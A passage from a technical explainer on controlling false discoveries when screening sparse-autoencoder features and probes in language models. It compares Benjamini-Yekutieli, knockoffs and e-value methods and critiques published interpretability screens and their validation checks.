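For m tests, L is approximately 0.58 plus the natural logarithm of m, or about 11 when m is 32,768. With a target of 10 per cent and almost all candidates null, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it is useless. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction divides the target by L before running the procedure, which lowers the bound to the original target.

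In the medical-advice screen, the correction lowers the target from 10 per cent to 0.97 per cent, which raises the cut-off from 3.42 to about 4.12 and shortens the list from 102 features to about 64. If the features are independent, fewer than one of the 64 would be null on average. The screen would lose about 30 real features to protect against patterns of dependence that may not be present.

A researcher who can predict the length of the list can do better. Fithian and Lei describe a family of corrections by Blanchard and Roquain, in which the researcher spreads weights over possible list lengths in advance. In the simplest case, all the weight goes on one length k. The researcher then reports every candidate with a p-value of at most αk/m, but only if there are at least k of them. The expected number of false hits is at most αk, and any reported list has at least k members, so the FDR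 is at most α under any dependence. With k = 80, the medical-advice screen would report about 96 features. If the features are independent, there is about a 5 per cent chance that fewer than 80 pass and the screen reports nothing.

### Calibrating each candidate separately

An analyst who knows the correlations doesn't need to guard against worst-case dependence. The FDR is a sum of contributions, one from each null, so it stays within α if no contribution exceeds α/m. Fithian and Lei's method uses this fact, adjusting the cut-off for each candidate until its contribution meets that limit.

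For normally distributed z-scores, it works as follows.

1. For candidate i, subtract from every other z-score the part that its correlation with z_i explains. If r is the correlation between z_i and z_j, this leaves z_j − r z_i. These remainders are independent of z_i.
2. Hold the remainders fixed and let z_i vary as it would under the null. For each value, rebuild the other z-scores, run Benjamini-Hochberg, and record 1/R if candidate i passes its cut-off and zero if it doesn't.
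3. Loosen or tighten the cut-off for candidate i until the average of these records is α/m.
4. Repeat for every candidate and report those that pass. If the final list is shorter than the calibration assumed, remove some hits at random by a second procedure.

For example, suppose one feature has a z-score of 4, a related feature has a z-score of 3, and their correlation is 0.8. The remainder for the related feature is 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.2. If the first z-score had been 1 and the remainder were the same, the related z-score would have been 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. The method therefore accounts for the fact that a large chance error in one z-score also raises the other.

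Fithian and Lei prove that their method keeps the FDR at or below α × m₀/m. Under positive dependence it reports at least as many candidates as Benjamini-Hochberg, and versions of it always do at least as well as the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. It requires a separate calibration for each candidate and, occasionally, a random step that could give two analysts different lists from the same data. The proof assumes the correlations are known, but with 800 prompts each estimated correlation has a standard error of up to about 0.035, and a screen of 16,384 features requires estimating 134 million correlations. The method looks better suited to screening a few hundred attention heads with plenty of prompts.

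### Knockoffs

Knockoffs replace the theoretical null with synthetic controls. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) introduced them for linear regression with more observations than variables, so a screen of 16,384 features would need more than 16,384 prompts. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) removed this limit with "model-X" knockoffs, which allow any relationship between the features and the label.

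The null hypothesis here is that a feature has no association with the label given the other features. Testing this can give very different results from testing features one at a time. Candès and colleagues describe a label that is 1 when exactly one of two random binary features is 1. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it, so both are non-null.

The researcher first creates a knockoff for each feature without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. A null feature and its knockoff are then indistinguishable, even given the labels.

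The next step scores them side by side. One option is the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The researcher fits it to the features and knockoffs together, then calculates

W_j = |coefficient of feature j| − |coefficient of its knockoff|.

A large positive W_j is evidence that the feature matters. Given the sizes of all the W values, each null's W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other nulls' signs. About as many nulls should therefore have W_j ≥ t as have W_j ≤ −t. The analyst can't see which features are null, but can estimate the number of false hits by counting all features with W_j ≤ −t. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that this count tends to be an overestimate, because it may include some real features.

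The knockoff+ rule reports every feature with W_j ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ α.

If 40 features have W of at least t and three have W of −t or lower, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40, which just meets a target of 10 per cent. Barber and Candès proved that adding 1 gives exact FDR control. Without it, the rule controls only the average of V/(R + 1/α), which is close to the FDR for long lists but can be much lower for short ones. Adding 1 also means that at a target of 10 per cent, knockoff+ reports either at least ten features or none.

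Knockoffs lose power when features are near-copies of each other. A knockoff must have the same correlations with the other features as its original does, so if one of those features is a near-copy of the original, the knockoff also resembles the original. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.95, and the researcher treats them alike, each must have a correlation of at least 0.90 with its own knockoff. W is then close to zero even if the feature matters.

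The guarantee also depends on knowing the joint distribution of the features. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) proves that when a researcher estimates this distribution, the FDR can rise in proportion to the error in estimating each feature's distribution given the others, and that in general this bound can't be improved much. The paper also points to cases where matching only the means, variances and correlations fails to control the FDR because the true distribution has heavy tails.

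A normal distribution describes SAE activations poorly. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on 10 per cent of prompts and zero on the rest. A normal knockoff with the same mean and variance would almost never be exactly zero and would be negative on about 37 per cent of prompts. Dependence between latents is a more serious problem. If a null latent fires only where a real latent is very active, a normal knockoff can match their correlation but not this pattern. A flexible importance measure may then score the original higher than its knockoff, which makes W positive more than half the time and the estimated number of false hits too low.

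The damage may be limited in practice. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) calls the assumption very strong, but it fitted mixtures of normal distributions to features with heavier tails and found the procedure "remarkably robust". Language model researchers also have an advantage over geneticists because they can learn the feature distribution from nearly unlimited unlabelled text. Having so much text also makes it easier to learn the distribution from data separate from the data used for selection, which *ARK* (2023) identifies as a requirement of earlier robustness theory.

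### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. An e-value of 20 or more can therefore occur under the null at most one time in 20. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proposed the e-BH rule. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

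m / (αk),

and reports the first k candidates. As *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) notes, this is Benjamini-Hochberg with 1/e in place of each p-value. But e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence, without a correction.

The proof is short. If the list has R hits, each hit has an e-value E_i of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE_i/m. Each false hit adds 1/R to the FDP. Therefore

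FDP ≤ (α/m) × (sum of E_i over all nulls).

The average of each E_i in that sum is at most 1, so the FDR is at most α × m₀/m. As in the proof for the posterior rule, dependence doesn't matter, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

A Bayes factor, the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null, can serve as an e-value. In the medical-advice screen, this is the ratio f₁(z)/f₀(z). Its average under the null is the integral of f₀ × f₁/f₀, which is the integral of f₁, or 1. With these ratios, e-BH would report about 50 features, those with z-scores beyond about 4.5, losing about half of the 102 hits in exchange for protection against dependence.

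*Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) cites a proof that every procedure that controls the FDR is e-BH applied to some set of e-values, so better e-values can in principle recover the lost power. In one method, described by Wang and Ramdas, an analyst who knows an e-value's distribution under the null may be able to multiply the e-value by a "boosting" factor, often between 1.3 and 10 in their examples.

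**A Bayes factor isn't always an e-value.** The calculation above requires the null to be a single, known distribution. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, point out that if the null covers many possible effects, the Bayes factor averages 1 over the prior for those effects, but may average more or less than 1 for a particular effect. Suppose null effects have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, measured in standard errors, and the alternative is unchanged. The Bayes factor then averages 0.65 for an effect of exactly zero, but 2.07 for a null effect of one standard error.

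A large screen can still control the false discovery rate when some null e-values average above 1. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that e-BH needs only the averages of all the null e-values to sum to at most m, the number of hypotheses tested. If the null effects have the assumed spread, the averages above and below 1 should roughly cancel out.

A wrong standard error is more dangerous than correlation between features. If the true standard deviation of null z-scores is above 1.05, the ratio f₁(z)/f₀(z) has an infinite mean under the null. Treating tokens as independent causes this, but correlation between features doesn't, because each null z-score still has a standard deviation of 1 over repeated datasets.

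The posterior probability that an effect is real can't exceed 1, but e-BH requires values of at least 10 at a target of 10 per cent. Posterior odds can be that large, but they aren't always e-values, which must average at most 1 under the null. Posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, so their average under a point null is the prior odds. If the prior odds favour a real effect by 9 to 1, that average is 9 and the posterior odds are not an e-value. In the medical-advice screen the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the posterior odds are a valid e-value but only 1/49 of the Bayes factor. An analyst who wants to use e-BH should first divide the posterior odds by the prior odds, which gives the Bayes factor.

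Wang and Ramdas argue that e-values can depend less on a precise model than p-values do. If an observation X is symmetric around zero under the null, then exp(λX − λ²X²/2) is an e-value for any λ fixed in advance, no matter how heavy the tails are. The researcher can combine e-values from independent observations by multiplying them.

The paired comparison of probes suits this method. Of 800 prompts, the trained network's probe alone was right on 80, and the random network's probe alone was right on 32. We score these prompts +1 and −1 respectively, and the rest zero, so the scores are symmetric about zero if neither probe is better. With λ = 0.4, the e-value is exp(0.4 × 48 − 0.08 × 112), or about 28,000. In a screen of 16,000 probes at a 10 per cent false discovery rate, this probe would pass only if at least five others had similarly strong evidence. The same comparison has a z-score of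 4.6, which would pass Benjamini-Hochberg even if no other probe did.

E-values also allow flexible data collection. In *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026), Lin, Ma and colleagues use the evidence so far to decide which hypothesis to sample next. They update each e-value by multiplication and apply e-BH after every step. The FDR stays within the target no matter when the researcher stops, and hits never drop off the list later. An ordinary p-value loses its guarantee if the researcher keeps adding prompts until the result looks good. A patching study could use this method to focus most of its compute on uncertain components.

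### Limiting the chance of a bad list

All these frequentist guarantees concern the average FDP, but a researcher running only one screen may prefer a limit on the probability of a high FDP.

An FDR bound implies a weak limit on the chance of a high false discovery proportion (FDP). If the FDR is at most α, the probability that the FDP reaches γ is at most α/γ. A target of 10 per cent therefore allows up to a 40 per cent chance that at least a quarter of the hits are false. To reduce that limit to 5 per cent by this argument alone, the target would have to be 1.25 per cent.

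Another option is to limit the number of false hits, as Carlson did. Suppose a researcher reports every candidate with a p-value below 0.05 × k/m. The expected number of false hits is at most 0.05k, so the probability of k or more is at most 5 per cent under any dependence. With k = 11, the medical-advice screen would report about 63 features, with at least a 95 per cent chance that no more than ten are false, an FDP of at most 16 per cent. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction gives about as many hits, but this guarantee is easier to apply to a single screen. Candès and colleagues note that knockoffs can control the same error rate.

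Wang and Ramdas also cite p-value methods by Genovese and Wasserman and by Goeman and Solari that control false discoveries using measures other than the FDR. Goeman and Solari's method gives an upper limit on the number of false hits that holds for every possible list at once, so a researcher can choose the list after seeing the results.

Joint posterior samples can also provide such a limit if the model includes the dependence. The researcher could accept a list only if its FDP is below 25 per cent in at least 95 per cent of samples. The list of 200 hits, each with a 0.10 probability of being null, would pass if the hits formed 40 independent blocks, but not if they formed ten or four.

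### Testing groups of features

When features are nearly interchangeable, it may be clear from the data that one of them matters but not which one. Machkour, Muma and Palomar (2024) say in *High-Dimensional False Discovery Rate Control for Dependent Variables* that knockoffs do not reliably control the FDR in this situation. The knockoff theorem also holds for correlated features, so such failures presumably come from imperfect knockoffs.

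The usual remedy for dependence is to cluster the features, keep one representative of each cluster, and screen only the representatives. This works well if the claim concerns whole clusters, as in studies that look for a relevant region of the genome, but it doesn't show which feature within a cluster matters.

Machkour and colleagues want to identify individual variables, so they penalise variables that are hard to distinguish in the data. Their method adds random dummy variables to the data and repeatedly runs a selection algorithm, stopping each run once a set number of dummies have been selected. It scores each real variable by how often it is selected before then. Two highly correlated variables are selected about equally often, even if only one matters. The method therefore lowers a variable's score more when another variable in its correlated group has a similar score. If two variables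 have equal scores, both scores are halved, and neither can then pass the cut-off, which is always at least one half. This protects the FDR, but it can discard a real feature along with a null feature that is correlated with it.

E-values offer a simpler way to test groups, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value under any dependence. The group's null is that every member is null. If all 90 copies of a latent have an e-value of 9,000, so does the group. If one member has 9,000 and the other 89 have 1, the group's e-value is only about 101. Averaging therefore works well for near-copies and badly for loose groups with only one non-null member. Testing groups also reduces the e-value each discovery needs. With half as many groups as features, each e-value needs to be only half as large for a list of the same length.

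After selecting groups, a researcher can apply e-BH to their members. Wang and Ramdas show that this controls the FDR under any dependence if the target is multiplied by the share of features that remain. If 200 of the 16,384 features remain, the target falls from 10 per cent to 0.12 per cent. The k-th largest e-value must then be at least 163,840/k, the same threshold as without the selection. Selecting groups first therefore makes the results easier to organise, but it doesn't make it easier for any feature to pass.

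### Comparing the methods

The table shows how many hits the medical-advice screen would have at an FDR target of 10 per cent if its features were independent. The count limit in the last row has no FDR target.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated-noise model (Sun and Stephens) | Correct standard errors; prior and noise of the assumed form | None for a finite screen; FDP stayed nearest the target in simulations | Higher than most methods in simulations |
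| Non-marginal rule (Chandra and Bhattacharya) | Correct joint posterior; small groups | Bayesian FDR, if the average of 1 − w_i is below the target | Higher than existing Bayesian rules in simulations |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Valid p-values; independence or PRDS | FDR | 102 hits |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | Valid p-values | FDR under any dependence | 64 hits |
| Preset list length, k = 80 | Valid p-values | FDR under any dependence | 96 hits, with about a 5% chance of none |
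| Conditional calibration (Fithian and Lei) | Known correlations | FDR | Similar to Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Knockoff+ | Known joint distribution of the features | FDR for association given the other features | Low for near-copies; at least ten hits or none |
| e-BH with Bayes factors | Point null; correct standard errors | FDR under any dependence | 50 hits |
| Count limit, k = 11 | Valid p-values | At least a 95% chance of no more than ten false hits, under any dependence | 63 hits |

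## What have screens of language models found, and do the hits survive checks?

Researchers have screened SAE features from real language models using knockoffs, e-BH and a limit on the number of false hits. The screens are small and test different null hypotheses, and researchers have checked few of the hits with a second, independent test.

### Knockoffs on Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar took the 32,768 features at one layer of Pythia-70M, kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and tested them on 4,096 film-review sentences with positive or negative labels. He gave each feature a knockoff and computed a score, W, as the size of the feature's lasso coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. At a target FDR of 10 per cent, 129 features passed the cut-off of 0.158.

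Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution and acknowledges in the abstract that the FDR guarantee relies on this Gaussian surrogate. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's introduction that the method controls the FDR "regardless of the underlying distribution", with no assumption of normality. A normal distribution fits these activations poorly, since even the ten strongest hits are inactive on between 26 and 95 per cent of the sentences. Enkhbayar didn't measure how far this mismatch moves the FDR from its target.

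Some of the features that the screen did not select are probably real, although Enkhbayar also concludes that these features, 75 per cent of the 512, "represent noise or spurious correlations". If the knockoffs are valid, a null feature's W is as likely to be negative as positive. W was positive for 332 features and therefore negative for at most 180, so about 150 or more of the 512 features should be non-null. If 10 per cent of the 129 hits are false, only about 116 of the hits are real, which leaves roughly 35 real features among those that Enkhbayar calls noise.

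A real feature could fail for at least two reasons. The null is conditional on the other 511 features, so a feature that shares its information with others may not pass. The knockoffs may also be too similar to the originals. Enkhbayar's construction lowers every feature's covariance with its own knockoff by the same amount, which can't exceed twice the smallest feature variance. A feature with ten times the smallest variance therefore has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its knockoff, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

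The paper describes the features with the most negative W as "actively misleading", but chance alone produces some negative values. Knockoff+ uses the negative values to estimate the number of false hits. For 129 features to pass at a 10 per cent false discovery rate, at most 11 could have a W of −0.158 or lower.

As further evidence, Enkhbayar reports that the hits' average W is 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest, and that Cohen's d between the two groups is 1.79. But selecting the top quarter of any set of numbers creates a gap. If all 512 values were noise from a normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio would still be about 2.0, and d, by the same formula, would be about 2.7. The d of 1.79 is therefore no evidence of real effects, and selection accounts for part of the 5.4 ratio. The excess of positive values is better evidence, since 332 of the 512 are positive and nulls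 would produce about 256, give or take 11.

The study includes no test on new sentences, and its classifier's 77.4 per cent accuracy was measured on the sentences used to fit it. Knockoffs are generated randomly, and Enkhbayar used only one seed, so another draw would probably change the list of selected features somewhat.

### Ablations on GPT-2 small

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tested whether particular features are necessary for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Khera ran the model with and without each feature, turned the paired results into e-values, and applied e-BH at a target of 5 per cent. Six of 89 candidates passed, so each had an e-value of at least 89 / (0.05 × 6), or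 about 297.

Gaussian knockoffs selected no features in the same data. This may be only weak evidence about the quality of the knockoffs, because at a target of 5 per cent, knockoff+ has to select at least 20 features or none. If only about six of the 89 features matter, it will nearly always select none.

Five of the six hits have published interpretations that fit the task. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the other candidates also have one. If 40 per cent of all candidates had such interpretations, six random picks would include five or more about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time if 80 per cent had them.

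Khera also ran the method on a synthetic task with known answers. It made no false discoveries in ten runs, and found features in proportion to the size of their causal effects. Ten runs are too few to measure a low error rate, because a method that makes a false discovery in 10 per cent of runs would still have a 35 per cent chance of making none in ten.

Khera's 6 in 89 and Enkhbayar's 129 in 512 shouldn't be compared, because Khera tested the effect of removing a feature, while Enkhbayar tested a feature's association with a label. Guo and colleagues add that neither study establishes the first-order effect of whichever intervention a researcher later wants to use, such as steering.

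### Features as a tool for studying text

Carlson uses SAE features to study what people write. He reanalyses an experiment in which some people read an explanation of inflation, and the next day everyone described in their own words why prices had risen. He ran the answers through a Gemma model with an SAE and tested whether the reading changed how often each feature fired. Because the people who read the explanation were chosen at random, a hit is evidence that the reading changed the answers, but not evidence of what the feature does inside Gemma.

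To limit the chance of k or more false hits, the method learns the correlations between features from the data.

1. For each person, calculate how far each feature's value is from its average.
2. Multiply each person's deviations by a random number from a standard normal distribution, using the same number for every feature, and add up the results. This imitates a screen in which every null is true, while keeping the correlations between features.
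3. Record the k-th largest total, repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile as the cut-off.
4. If at least k features pass, use them to calculate a lower cut-off for the remaining features, and continue until no more pass.

The table shows the results at a 5 per cent error level. The last column assumes four false hits, the maximum the guarantee allows in 95 per cent of repeated studies.

| What the treated group did | People | Features tested | Hits, k = 1 | Hits, k = 5 | FDP with four false hits |
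|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 | 2% |
| Read a news article on inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 | 24% |
| Saw a tweet whose author had first read an article | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| Had access to ChatGPT for a writing task | 138 | 5,435 | Not reported | 128 | 3% |

In the first experiment, a Bonferroni correction gives 97 hits. Accounting for correlation adds only nine, and tolerating up to four false hits adds another 56.

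Carlson also shows how to turn this guarantee into a limit on the FDP. The researcher adds the next q strongest candidates to a list of R hits and assumes the worst, that all q are false. With 95 per cent probability, the FDP is then at most

(k − 1 + q) / (R + q).

The researcher could keep this below 10 per cent by extending the list of 162 to 175. The list of 17 can't meet the limit because four false hits would be 24 per cent of it, so the method would report nothing.

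The proof holds only if k⁸ is small compared with the sample size, after allowing for other terms. Even when k is 5, k⁸ is 390,625. Carlson therefore recommends checking the method by randomly assigning people to imaginary treatments and counting the hits, all of which must be false. In the tweet experiment, the method passed this test for values of k above 1,700, so the proof's limit on k seems far stricter than necessary.

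The result of the first experiment is also partly known. The explanation was pent-up demand, and the original researchers, who coded the answers by hand, found that mentions of it rose by 37.8 percentage points. In Carlson's screen, a feature for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by nearly as much. But the hits overlap, and three in the ChatGPT experiment correspond to the same phrase, "I hope this email finds you well".

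A language model writes a description of each hit, and another model uses it to predict which held-out texts activate the feature. Carlson calls a hit well interpreted if these predictions are more than 75 per cent accurate. This is a weak standard for rare features, because if a feature fires on 5 per cent of texts, a description that matches no texts is 95 per cent accurate. Carlson also defines precision and recall, which would reveal this problem, but the applications use accuracy.

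Checking candidates' descriptions can eliminate far more of them than statistical tests do. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando searched for features specific to a language or topic. After applying statistical filters, they used a language model to judge whether the remaining candidates fitted the requested category, and it kept between 0.2 and 4.0 per cent of them. A rejected candidate may still be a correct statistical finding, since a feature's activations can differ between Spanish and English prompts without the feature being about Spanish. In another model, the same search rediscovered neurons that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

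### How many associations survive ablation?

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compares association with causal effect on a larger scale. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used separate sets of Wikipedia articles to train the SAEs, assign a concept to each feature, and test the features by ablation.

The researchers defined a feature's concept as the next token most over-represented when the feature fired. For example, if "York" comes next 10 per cent of the time when a feature fires and 0.1 per cent of the time overall, the feature's enrichment for "York" is 100. The researchers accepted any feature with an enrichment above 4.

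They first tried this test on 16 artificial nulls, four for each layer: a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a feature, and a feature that almost never fired. The test rejected all 16, but they were easy to reject because none had an enrichment above 1.2. Even the noisy copies had lost nearly all the enrichment of the original features, which ranged from 137 to 187. In an earlier run with a different definition of a concept, one noisy copy passed with an enrichment of 69.

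The researchers then tested the 150 most enriched features from each layer. They removed each feature's contribution and checked whether the model became worse at predicting the feature's concept than at predicting other tokens, by more than 1.96 standard errors. Of the 600 features, 191 had concepts that were too rare in the third set of articles to test, and four had no suitable control. The other 405 were tested, and 45 per cent passed, with the share ranging from 24 to 58 per cent across layers.

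For comparison, they also tested matched controls, which were features with similar firing rates and activations but different concepts. Only 0.5 per cent passed under a majority rule over three controls per feature. With one control per feature, about 2 per cent passed, close to the 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Strong enrichment is therefore informative about causal effects, even though more than half of the enriched features failed.

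The researchers chose their main comparison before the first run, and it gave 46 per cent against 7 per cent. They then made several changes to the analysis, including using separate data to choose and test concepts, and disclosed them all. The support for enriched features barely changed.

The 45 per cent pass rate in the ablation test is weak evidence about how many associations were false discoveries. An association is a false discovery only if the feature has no real tendency to fire before its concept. A feature might reliably fire before "York" while other parts of the model do the predicting. The association would then be true, even though it fails the ablation test.

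The ablation test also misses some causal effects. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions that should influence the concept, according to the model's gradients. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90 per cent of these directions. In Pythia-410M, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so the control couldn't validate the test. A second test, which activated each feature where it was normally inactive, supported 65 per cent of the 405 features, and 70 per cent passed at least one of the two tests.

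The 405 features aren't a random sample of associations either. Between 605 and 1,453 features per layer passed the enrichment threshold, and the researchers tested only the strongest whose concepts were common enough. Counting the features with rare concepts as failures would lower the support rate from 45 to 31 per cent. To estimate the share of false associations, the researchers would have to measure enrichment again on new articles and allow for chance in both measurements.

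Token counts can also mislead when a concept is rare. Of the 191 features that the researchers couldn't test, 118 had the same concept, the "send" in "Townsend". It appeared 140 times in the articles used to assign concepts, all in one article. A screen that treated those tokens as independent could report more than 100 strong hits based on that one article.

### Five checks for a new screen

The medical-advice screen could use all five of these checks, which detect different failures.

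| Check | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Hits produced by faulty code, tuning or cut-offs | Hidden covariates; some faulty knockoffs |
| Randomised networks | Results that don't depend on training | Learned associations without a causal effect |
| Planted effects | Low power; an FDP above the target | Problems missing from the simulation |
| Fresh data | Lucky hits; exaggerated effects | Covariates that also affect the new data |
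| Second SAE seed | Features peculiar to one training run | Errors in the prompts or labels |

To check a screen, the researcher can randomly shuffle the "medical" and "other" labels and repeat the whole analysis, including any filtering or tuning. Every hit is then false. A Benjamini-Hochberg screen at 10 per cent should report hits in no more than about one shuffle in ten, so hits in 30 of 100 shuffles would indicate a problem. The labels should be shuffled between whole prompts, or between whole templates if several prompts share one, because shuffling them between individual tokens would destroy the dependence that the check depends on preserving.

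A knockoff screen can pass a label-shuffling check even with bad knockoffs. With the true labels, a null feature gains an advantage over its knockoff if it tracks a feature with a real effect more closely than the knockoff does. Shuffling the labels removes the real effect and therefore the advantage, so the check doesn't reveal the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems: estimation error, a poorly fitting explanation, several incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Tests on randomised networks mostly address the mismatch, as with the sentiment probes on the untrained BERT. They don't show which of several equally well-fitting explanations is right.

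This check takes a lot of computation for individual candidates. In a screen of 16,000 probes with 100 hits at a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the weakest hit needs a p-value of about 0.0006 or less. A researcher would need about 1,600 randomised networks to obtain a p-value that small by ranking a probe against its own random counterparts.

Each randomised network needs a new SAE, whose features don't correspond to the original ones, but the researcher can still compare summary statistics, such as the number of hits or the strongest effect. Researchers have found apparently interpretable SAE features in randomly initialised transformers, so it isn't enough for the features to look meaningful.

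To measure the false discovery proportion (FDP), a researcher needs a screen in which the real effects are known. One way to create one is to shuffle the labels, pick 300 features, and make each fire on an extra 10 per cent of the prompts in one group. Any hit outside the 300 is then false. Repeating this shows the average FDP and how much it varies when the null features have realistic correlations.

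A similar simulation could test the Gaussian surrogate in Enkhbayar's study. A researcher would keep the real activations of the 512 features, generate an artificial label from 100 of them, and run the knockoff screen. The other 412 features would be null by construction, so the share of hits that came from them would show whether the screen meets its 10 per cent target.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* presents a method that selects SAE features that predict an outcome, then describes each one in words. On synthetic datasets with known hypotheses, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than those of other methods. F1 combines precision (the share of hits that are right) and recall (the share of right answers found), so it can't replace an FDP. A list with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has the same F1 as one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9.

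Researchers who test a screen on simulated data should also plant the kind of effect they want to claim. A simulation that plants only associations can't show whether the screen finds causes. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, notes that SAE evaluations rely mostly on correlational measures.

Real hits often fail to pass the same cut-off again on new data. In the medical-advice screen, a feature with a z-score of 4 has a 0.90 probability of being real, but even a real one has only about a 55 per cent chance of passing the cut-off of 3.42 again on 800 new prompts. A more sensible test is whether the new z-score exceeds 1.96 in the same direction. A real feature of this kind would pass about 88 per cent of the time, and a null one 2.5 per cent. Out of 100 such hits, about 90 should be real and about 80 should pass. A pass rate of 50 per cent would suggest that the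 original probabilities were too high.

The new prompts should differ from the old ones in ways that shouldn't matter, such as author, length and format. Otherwise, a difference in length that produced a false hit the first time will produce it again. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses a language model to generate texts similar to those that activate a feature, then measures how reliably the feature fires on them. This can show, for example, that a feature that appears to represent medical advice responds to only some of it.

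Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds learn different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested how much this matters for ablation in image models. Li matched each feature with the one in a second SAE whose direction was most similar overall, removed the two features separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

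Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and number of features. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. The results may differ for language models, but they show that a feature's causal effect can depend heavily on the training run.

Similar directions aren't enough for a pair to pass. Li also calculates an error from what the two features add at the layer itself:

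error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ is the similarity of their activations across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. If c is 0.95, ρ is 0.90 and r is 1, the error is 0.29, just above Li's limit of 0.25. Predictions from this formula disagreed with the full output test for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs in the first set of test images, so it could serve as a cheap first check.

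*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure how consistent features are across training runs. In its experiments on language models, more consistent features had more similar explanations.

A hit with no match in the second SAE may still be real, because the second SAE may have split the concept across several features. A match is not independent confirmation if both SAEs process the same 800 prompts, because an unlucky sample or a difference in prompt length will affect both in much the same way. Running the second SAE on fresh prompts of matched length avoids both the shared sample and the length difference.
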